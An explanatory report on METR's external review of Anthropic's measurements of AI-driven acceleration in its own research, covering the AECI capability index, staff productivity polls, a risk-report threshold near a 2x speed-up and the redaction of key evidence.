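Anthropic has moved furthest towards measuring the speed of progress. It uses AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and examined these scores, including those of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

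The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration was smaller than it appears.

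AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, which limits its use for testing whether coding skill is a good proxy for AI research ability. If better coding models led to faster growth in AECI, that would support the claim that coding skill helps a company improve its scores on checkable tasks, but it would not show that coding skill speeds up AI research as a whole.

Measured progress has risen far less than employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI still contributed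 mainly as an assistant, not through fully autonomous work.

Direct measures have not made the safety decision easy. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Given this uncertainty, an estimate just below the threshold hardly differs from one just above it, and the public wording made the distinction sound firmer than it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates"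 the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The September finding of no sustained doubling may therefore have been correct by a narrow margin, or already out of date when Anthropic published it.

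Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the same details would show how much of the acceleration came from better coding.
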